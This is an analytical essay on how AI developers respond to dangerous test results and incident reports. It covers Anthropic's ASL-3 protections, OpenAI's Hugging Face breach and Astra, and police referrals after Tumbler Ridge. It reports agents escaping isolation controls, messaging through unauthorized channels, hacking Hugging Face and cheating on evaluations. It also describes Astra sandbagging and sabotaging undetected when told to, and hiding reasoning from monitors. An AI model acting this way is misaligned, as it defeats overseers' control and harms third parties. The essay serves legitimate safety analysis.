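Anthropic chose its response before it had a positive result. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, paired levels of model ability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. The third set, ASL-3, applied to models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

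Tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 were inconclusive. In one trial, people drafting plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model's help and 25% with only the internet. Anthropic could not say that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 protections, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It released Opus 4 on 22 May with those protections as a precaution and kept testing. Doctors similarly tell the parents of a baby with high octanoylcarnitine to keep feeding the baby regularly while they wait for the confirming test. Acting on an unconfirmed result makes sense when the action is easy and does little harm.

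The protections were tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and classifiers that block conversations about making such weapons. Anthropic had already tested such classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, January 2025) reported that automated attacks got past an unprotected model 86% of the time and a protected one 4.4%. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public challenge the next month, 4 of 339 participants still got answers to all eight forbidden questions. Nobody can say how many attacks with such weapons the classifiers have prevented, because nobody knows how many people would have tried to build one with an unprotected model or how many would have succeeded.

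Anthropic also changed part of the plan eight days before the release, revising its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders at the company. Anthropic may have had good practical reasons, but a developer that can change a requirement just before it applies is not really bound by it.

Anthropic had also made a stronger promise in its policy, to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development among the features that developers' policies shared. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead.

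This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company prevents only the harm its own models would do and may leave less careful companies in the lead. But pausing is the only response a developer can always have ready, whatever the test finds, and the promise was most valuable when nobody had invented a safeguard. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the statement's organisers cited the decision in criticising the company.

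OpenAI makes a smaller concession to the same worry in its framework. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the competitor. But OpenAI still had a commitment to halt in the summer of 2026, when two events tested it within a few weeks.

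### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading public model at the time, was mainly responsible. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, exchanged messages through unauthorized channels, and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

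The agents were mostly trying to cheat, though a few refused to join in. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not find an answer looked for one elsewhere, and those that reasoned longest took the greatest risks.

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards on purpose. Its framework calls for testing a version that rarely refuses, because evaluators learn little about a model's hacking ability when it declines to hack. This is harmless with a weak model, but a strong enough model can cause the very damage the test was meant to warn about, so evaluators need protections in place before they start.

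OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams noticed the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to the agents' messages. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the security team fixed an outage the agents had caused and let the evaluations resume, without understanding what the messages meant. OpenAI did not begin to shut the runs down until 19 July, after another alert. The agents had entered Hugging Face's systems about a week earlier.

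The June alert was a true positive that came two weeks before the breach. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early signs contributed to the incident. A more sensitive detector would not have helped the staff on call in June, because they already had the alert.

Some of the missing protection already existed too but had not been used where it was needed, much as penicillin worked but had not reached children with sickle cell disease who needed it. OpenAI later recreated the conditions and found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The company was also already using other models to monitor agents' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said OpenAI had underestimated what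 the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though the extra time would have helped only if someone had acted on the alert. OpenAI had already used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so replaying the incident was an easier test than the next incident will be.

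The most important repair may therefore be the new rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June they could let a run continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI has also said more clearly which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated the models' behaviour independently and published their own report.

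### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI reached its first finding about Astra on 6 August, while it was still repairing its research systems. A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had met this threshold. The first positive result for Claude Opus 4 was also a failure to rule out a threshold.

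Confirming the result took more than cheap tests. Astra scored 100% on an automated benchmark of exploiting known flaws, but a perfect score cannot show how much more a model can do, and OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data. So it built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected web browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. This was stronger evidence than most AI evaluations provide, because the testers had watched the model do what the definition describes.

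The 2025 framework had listed safeguards for the High threshold but not for this one. OpenAI followed the framework's instructions only in part:

| The 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | It announced a revision on 18 August, 11 days after saying it could not rule out Critical |
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | It paused some training for two weeks, then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls, and held back its largest run until 28 August |
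| Have adequate safeguards during development | It paused Astra work that did not meet the new security rules and monitored the rest |
| Have adequate safeguards before release | It declared them sufficient on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September |

This was less than the halt the framework describes. The two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident covered certain training runs rather than all work on Astra. OpenAI could fairly reply that a complete stop would also have stopped the experiments it needed to develop and test the safeguards, which would be a good reason to write an exception for safety work into the rule. Still, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability.

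As part of its new safeguards, OpenAI isolated the computers that train and test its models more strictly from the internet and from each other, and encrypted the saved copies of Astra. Before staff could use a new Astra model widely, it had to pass tests of whether it behaved as intended and then go through a period of restricted use.

In OpenAI's monitoring system, small detectors check every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff have another 30 minutes to decide what to do, so a dangerous run could continue for an hour. In November OpenAI described a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to the Japanese news report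 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Almost all of the delay therefore comes from noticing the problem and deciding how to respond. OpenAI hopes eventually to let software shut down the most serious cases automatically.

A new evaluation can take a few days to write, but responding to this one slowed a large part of OpenAI for weeks. The company moved staff to security and safety work, and wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. On 18 August, engineers had still not moved many of its research jobs to safer systems. Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, close to what Anthropic's early classifiers needed.

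The safeguards can also disrupt users' legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may mistake such work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it, even when it has nothing to do with security. OpenAI at first gave Astra's full hacking ability only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Restricting access limits what attackers can do, but it also keeps many defenders from using Astra to find flaws and fix them.

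OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it publicly. The company may have had less organisation behind the decision than before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says the team's research leaders all report to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in separate groups now handle biological and cyber risks.

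### Evidence for Astra's safeguards

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests of the safeguards:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests written to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |
| Resisted malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading | 96.23% | 99.79% |
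| Serious misbehaviour flags in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

All four results favour Astra, and some of the gains are large. Its failure rate on the disguised hacking requests fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give slightly better than even odds that at least one got through. False positives accumulate on a long screening panel in the same way. Real attempts are not independent, and they have to get past classifiers and account checks that this test left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a more realistic test, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers and a single success counts as a failure for the model. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too, and the result is more convincing because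 OpenAI had not used those attackers in training.

The second test imitates the Hugging Face incident. Sol tried to cheat in more than half of the trials and Astra never did, which is far too big a difference to be chance if there were more than a handful of trials. What the difference predicts is less clear, because OpenAI had trained Astra with the incident in mind and models sometimes recognise a test. Six days after the release, the company added a note to the card saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

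The halving of flags is the hardest result to interpret because, in the same release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Monitors rely heavily on that reasoning. If they caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, they would raise half as many flags for Astra even if the two models misbehaved equally often. Nothing suggests that the difference in detection was so large, and the monitors also look at actions, which are harder to hide. Still, the number of flags alone cannot show whether Astra misbehaved less or the monitors missed more.

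When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that it asked for this behaviour, and that Astra otherwise respected restrictions more often than Sol. These points offer some reassurance about Astra, but much less about a later model that might conceal something without being told to. The same monitoring is supposed to be the second safeguard against such a model.

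OpenAI has tested its containment more rigorously. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes setting the company's strongest models to attack its new research environments, where they found further weaknesses. This is useful evidence because the test checks for the same event as a real escape, whereas a refusal rate is only a proxy for misuse. It also means that, after Astra's release, OpenAI was still discovering how its containment could fail.

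### Treating behaviour in small models

Isolation and monitoring limit what a model can do without changing how it tends to behave, but some evidence suggests that developers can change those tendencies too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as safety researchers on small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

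This suggests that a positive result on a good behavioural test can often lead to a fix, and that finding fixes may come to take little effort, as writing tests did. Both depend on a clear score. An agent can try many methods and keep whichever lowers the score, but if the score misses part of the problem, the agent may find a method that treats only the part it measures. To validate one of these fixes, researchers would need to apply it to a large model and show that the model causes less trouble in use, as OpenAI tried to do when it measured sycophancy in real conversations.

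Small models are a good place to begin because researchers can train them repeatedly at little cost and compare treated and untreated copies. Frontier models are harder to study because they may recognise the tests, and their developers rarely release untreated copies.

### Outside grades for developers' plans

Developers still mostly decide for themselves whether a safeguard is sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the written policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%. Anthropic was graded before it gave up its unilateral commitments to pause.

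The median score for treating risks, which includes safeguards, was 21%. Developers tended to promise to develop protections without specifying them in advance. Protections against losing control of a model were the least developed, and were often just a list of research directions. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a stated limit, a claim that safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk, such as the one OpenAI made for Astra, has no fixed meaning that an outsider could check.

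Stelling and colleagues wanted developers to state that if a model reaches a certain measured level of danger, its safeguards must reach a certain measured level of effectiveness, or development stops. For Astra, OpenAI had defined the level of danger but had published no number for the effectiveness of the safeguards. It reported a refusal rate of 91.5% without having said beforehand what rate would be enough.

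The grades record only whether a policy contains a commitment, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The graders work for SaferAI, whose staff also helped write the risk management framework behind the criteria, so a low score partly means that a developer organised its policy differently. Vague wording still matters, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

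*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critical commentary on the 2025 version, found the proposed protections against misuse reasonable but some of those against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) "quite worrying". It argued that the security principles were too general for anyone to judge the measures.

OpenAI has moved towards the graders' position since the summer. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documents before any large reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework for them.

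In a safety case, a developer can argue that an AI model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. For hacking, Astra's results rule out the first argument. The second has become harder to make because the model's reasoning reveals less, and the third depends on behavioural tests that the model may recognise as tests. OpenAI would have to combine the last two and show that they would not fail together, as they could if a model that misbehaves is also good at hiding it.

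By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised a further proposal that would require all leading developers to show that their safeguards work before going past agreed levels of ability. OpenAI's reason was similar to Kaplan's: a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, and Astra did worse on this than its predecessor. The proposal does not specify how well a model would have to do to pass.

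## AI incident reports and usage alerts: who acts on them, 2020 to 2026

Once a model is in use, developers and governments learn of problems from news stories, legally required reports, and software that monitors users' conversations. A report can help prevent harm only if someone who receives it can act on it, but the rules for acting on reports are much less developed than those for collecting them.

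### Databases built from news

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020. It indexes harm and near harm from AI systems, mostly as described by journalists, and is explicitly modeled on the databases that aviation and computer security use to learn from failures. Booth (2026), a reporter at *Time*, cites it as showing that reported incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. By October 2025, that year's total had passed 2024's.

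Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries in the database from May to July 2026, up from 108 from November to January. Much of this rise of more than a third may reflect what the editors chose to read. Of the 25 entries on political influence, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of faked videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local news. Other entries describe events several years old. Atherton warns against using these clusters to measure how often harm occurs, and the warning applies equally to the total.

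The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor that uses software to sort news articles and also counts hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. Its total was about 18,935 when the newest entry was dated 10 November 2026, and about 19,565 on 2 December. It grew by roughly 29 a day, compared with fewer than two a day for the AI Incident Database. The newest entry in December was a Dutch company's lawsuit over the use of its product data to train ChatGPT, which is much less serious than a death or a break-in. Incidents have also fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the growth comes from journalists writing more about AI.

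AI incident databases are open to anyone, and researchers and reporters read them. But an entry does not oblige the developer to respond or a regulator to open a case.

### Reports that the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require developers to report some incidents themselves. The main duties in the United States and Europe are these:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
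|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State emergency services office | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours | New York State | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
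| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, property or the environment; serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days, under a code of practice | European AI Office and national authorities | Duty since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death or other serious harm | 2 to 15 days | National regulators | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

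California defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and deception only if it raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so their behaviour could qualify only as deception, and even that is open to dispute.

Those who receive incident reports have few duties. California's emergency services office must review developers' reports and, from 2027, publish a yearly summary without companies' names, but the law does not require it to stop or fix anything. There is no public count of the reports so far. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems go further and require a national regulator to take appropriate measures within seven days of hearing about a serious incident. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, has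 postponed the duties for those systems, so the strongest requirement to respond does not yet apply to much.

These laws are still useful because developers know about failures that no journalist has seen, and a reporting deadline makes those failures harder to hide. But a state office that receives a report about a frontier model will usually depend on the developer to explain what happened and fix the problem.

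### Alerts on conversations

Developers collect far more warnings than they pass on. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI handles signs of possible violence. Automated systems, including classifiers and lists of banned material, flag a conversation or account. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. If the investigators see an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police. Users can appeal a ban.

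OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country, and no count of arrests or of the conversations it had searched. OpenAI said the referrals were disrupting violent plots, and cited two news stories as support. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said which statistics the reports will include.

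The numbers are much larger for child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports (about 700 a day) in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. American law requires companies to report apparent abuse material they find, and software can compare an uploaded file with images already known to be illegal. There is no similar reference set for threats, so a reviewer has to judge whether a writer means a threat.

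Police who receive a referral must make their own judgement. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news report based on *USA Today*, describes a Florida case in which they acted quickly. A 25-year-old man had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI informed the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Officers visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of his harassment and threats, and arrested the man the same month. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges in return for eight years' probation and no prison term.

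This is probably the kind of result that OpenAI hopes for. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but she was in distress, and the police had her evidence as well as his chats. Rijo describes a less clear case in Brazil. OpenAI's information reached Brazil through the FBI, and police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. A court released him after 54 days with an electronic tag and an order to keep away from the boy. His lawyer denies the accusation and says investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida officers also had only one side of the conversation. Without the model's replies, it is harder to judge from a referral whether a user was planning a crime or writing a story with the model's encouragement.

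OpenAI is also adding responses that don't involve the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence.

OpenAI also says it may alert parents when its system and its reviewers detect acute distress. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, but no alert arrived. OpenAI describes these alerts as rare, and new accounts with invented users may not be representative of real ones. Still, parents who expect an alert would reasonably assume their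 child is safe if none arrives.

### Twenty thousand real conversations

Few developers have published how often their alerts are right. The most informative study is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, an AI system for mental health support whose users may mention suicide or self-harm. The users had agreed to share their conversations for research. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

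Ash has two layers of protection. The model can respond to a worrying message with a crisis line number, and a separate classifier can display a banner with the same kind of help. The researchers checked both by having another AI model judge each conversation four times. Psychologists then read the conversations that this judge had flagged and the classifier had missed.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
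|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's flags needed | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicide or self-harm risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but user got no crisis information | 3 | 0 |

The researchers raised the threshold in December because the September rule produced more false positives than the psychologists could review. About one in six of the conversations they read in September was a true case, compared with about half in December. The higher threshold could have missed more people, but psychologists had also read the September conversations with only one or two flags and found none in which a user at risk had gone without crisis information. The change therefore looks like a sensible way to save the psychologists' time.

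Reading only flagged conversations cannot reveal the risks that the software judge misses, so psychologists also read 600 conversations chosen at random, without knowing how it had classified them. Six contained a real risk. The judge had flagged all six (100% sensitivity) and five of the other 594 (99.2% specificity), so its positive predictive value was 6 out of 11, or 55%. Ash had given crisis information in all six true cases.

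With no misses in 600 conversations, the upper 95% limit on missed cases is about 3 divided by 600, or 0.5% of all conversations. Only 1% of the conversations contained a risk, so this limit would allow Ash to miss up to about half of the people who needed help. The judge's sensitivity is similarly uncertain, with a confidence interval from 54% to 100%, because there were only six such cases. The wider audit found only three failures among 20,000 conversations, which suggests that the true rate is much lower, but it relied on the judge to find them.

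The follow-up is easy here because a person who sees a crisis number by mistake loses very little. Stamatis and colleagues measured whether users received the number, but not whether anyone called it or was safer afterwards. The test is good, but giving people the number, unlike the diet for PKU, has not been shown to help.

### A rare danger among 800 million users

When the danger is rarer, a smaller share of the same test's flags are correct. Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. If the judge from the Ash study worked equally well on ChatGPT's users, it would flag all 1.2 million and about 6.7 million others, so roughly one flag in seven would be correct.

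Suppose instead that one user in a million is planning to attack someone, which makes 800 people a week. This rate is invented, because nobody knows the real one. The formula for positive predictive value then gives these results for a test that misses nobody:

| Specificity | People wrongly flagged each week | People flagged for each true case |
|---|---|---|
| 99.16%, as in the Ash study | 6.7 million | About 8,400 |
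| 99.99% | 80,000 | 101 |
| 99.999% | 8,000 | 11 |

A company that spent five minutes on each flag would need about 14,000 full-time reviewers at the first level and about 170 at the second. If the police visited everyone flagged at the second level, they would question 100 innocent people for every dangerous one.

Human reviewers can improve on this a great deal. If they cleared 99 of every 100 false alarms at the second level and kept every true case, half of the people they referred would be dangerous. But they read the same words the software scanned, whereas a newborn's confirming test gives new information. A reviewer at OpenAI cannot visit the user's home or ask a neighbour about guns. Police can do both, but by then any innocent person referred to them has already come under suspicion.

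Acting without review is faster but can cause serious mistakes. Atherton's roundup includes a case in which automated moderation on Discord, a messaging service, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users in July 2026 over harmless images. A service can restore banned accounts, which is much easier than undoing an arrest.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

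The best first-hand account is a letter of 26 February from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026) writes that an automated system detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account, and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) had already reported that the company considered contacting the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) heard from OpenAI only after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

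The detector worked, and a person read what it found. The decision depended on the threshold for a referral. AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* gives that threshold as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Gizmodo had described much the same rule earlier, when OpenAI first explained how it monitored conversations.

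OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Reviewers can now refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time if they still see a risk of imminent violence. Specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary says that OpenAI would have referred the banned account under these rules. She dates the work with experts to "several months" before the letter, which suggests that at least some of the change came before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the change was made, but OpenAI did not answer. If the new criteria were in place by the winter, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, just as California's researchers retested stored blood spots for SCAD deficiency. O'Leary does not mention such a review.

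The ban applied to only one ChatGPT account, and the shooter evidently opened or kept another. OpenAI discovered the second account after the police named the shooter; its system for catching returning users had missed the account. OpenAI gave the account to the police and promised to improve the system.

The content of the shooter's messages is less certain, and O'Leary does not describe them. In September *Mother Jones* published an account of conversations in which ChatGPT supposedly explained how to get round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the *Mother Jones* article does not describe its sources. If the account is accurate, ChatGPT's replies contributed to the danger, and a faster referral would have addressed only part of it.

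Nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police might have visited and found nothing they could act on. They might have removed weapons or got the teenager into treatment, but the effect of either might not have lasted the eight months until the attack. In Florida, officers could make an arrest because the suspect's former girlfriend had kept the threats he sent her. Nothing made public shows whether Canadian officers would have found comparable evidence. Still, a referral would have given them a chance to intervene, and a visit by a trained officer is a small burden compared with eight deaths.

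However, this case alone is not enough to judge OpenAI's old threshold for reporting users to the police. It is well known because the banned user went on to kill, just as doctors once knew only the histidinemia patients who were unwell. A fair judgment would require following everyone OpenAI had banned over violence and counting how many hurt anyone. OpenAI has not published that number, so nobody can say how many harmless people will be reported to the police under the looser rule for each attack it prevents.

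The pressure has mostly been towards more reporting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. The Logic reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called O'Leary's promises "cold comfort" and wanted federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. Seven victims' families have sued OpenAI (The Verge, *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI*, 2026). The province also sued, in California (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026), and its attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). A company in this position will tend to refer more people to the police, because it can be sued over a referral it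 failed to make, while the people it refers wrongly are mostly unknown to the public.

### Hospitals and aviation

Hospitals have collected large numbers of incident reports for decades. By 2019 England's health service was receiving more than two million a year. Yet incident reports miss most of the harm to patients. In a 2011 study in *Health Affairs*, David Classen and colleagues found 393 injuries from care in 795 patients' records at three American hospitals. Staff had reported four of them. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2012 that hospital reporting systems captured 14% of the harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The two figures differ because the studies used different methods. The inspector general also found that hospitals seldom changed their practices after a report.

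In a 2016 study in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, Imogen Mitchell and colleagues asked patient safety specialists why incident reporting had achieved less than they hoped. The specialists said that reports were handled poorly, doctors took little part, and too little visible action followed. Nurses who see no action after a report have little reason to file another. Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in medicine and aviation, argued in the same journal that health services had copied aviation's habit of collecting reports but neglected the investigations that made them useful.

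Airlines learned the need to share safety warnings from a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

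In 1976 the United States set up a national reporting system for aviation, which NASA runs so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to their regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Analysts read them, remove the names and alert whoever can fix the problem, such as an airport with a confusing runway sign. If a part is dangerous, the Federal Aviation Administration can order every owner of that aircraft model to repair or replace it.

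So a large volume of reports does not in itself make a system useless. Flying became safer for many other reasons, including better engines and cockpit warnings, and nobody has isolated how much the reports contributed. But aviation has staff whose job is to read the reports and an authority that can order repairs. A single order can also cover thousands of identical aircraft. AI developers have this last advantage, since OpenAI could withdraw a sycophantic model from all its users in about a day. An alert about a violent user is more like a hospital report, because each person's circumstances differ and need separate attention.

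### Software flaws and hurried patches

When someone reports a computer security flaw, the obvious remedy is to patch it. AI has made such reports much easier to produce, whether or not they are correct. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a free program that moves data between computers, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year identified a real flaw. Volunteers had to read the rest too, many of them written with AI. The project stopped paying for reports in early 2026.

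Better AI tools reduce false alarms, but keeping up with the real flaws they find is a harder problem. If a tool finds 100 real flaws a month in a program and its maintainers can repair 60, the backlog grows by 40 a month. Each repair has to close the flaw without breaking anything else, and then every organisation that uses the program has to install it. Delay is dangerous because attackers can use similar tools to find the same flaws.

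Patching flaws in a hurry is risky too. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency between 11 and 17 November 2026. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. But organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and the director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on that work. Testing each patch for longer will prevent some of these failures, but it will leave known flaws open to attack in the meantime.

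## How far the comparison holds

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between newborn screening and AI testing, so no one has yet criticized the one drawn here. The nearest work is *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), which asks how much testing the European Union can fairly demand of a developer. It weighs what an evaluation tells a regulator about a risk against the burden on the company, and suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the first results are worrying or unclear. One of its examples is a hacking test that shows the model which lines of code contain the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but one that succeeds may still be harmless. The paper calls this a "screening evaluation", and it resembles the newborn heel-prick test,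 where a positive result has to be followed by a confirming test.

Judging a test only by how much it reveals about a risk leaves out what happens after the result. Newborn screening often got into trouble at that stage, when a laboratory had a correct result and nobody knew what to do with it. A fair comparison should also measure the response.

### What a test is worth

Decision theorists value a test by what people gain from choosing an action after the result instead of before it:

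value of a test = expected loss if people choose before the result − expected loss if they choose after it

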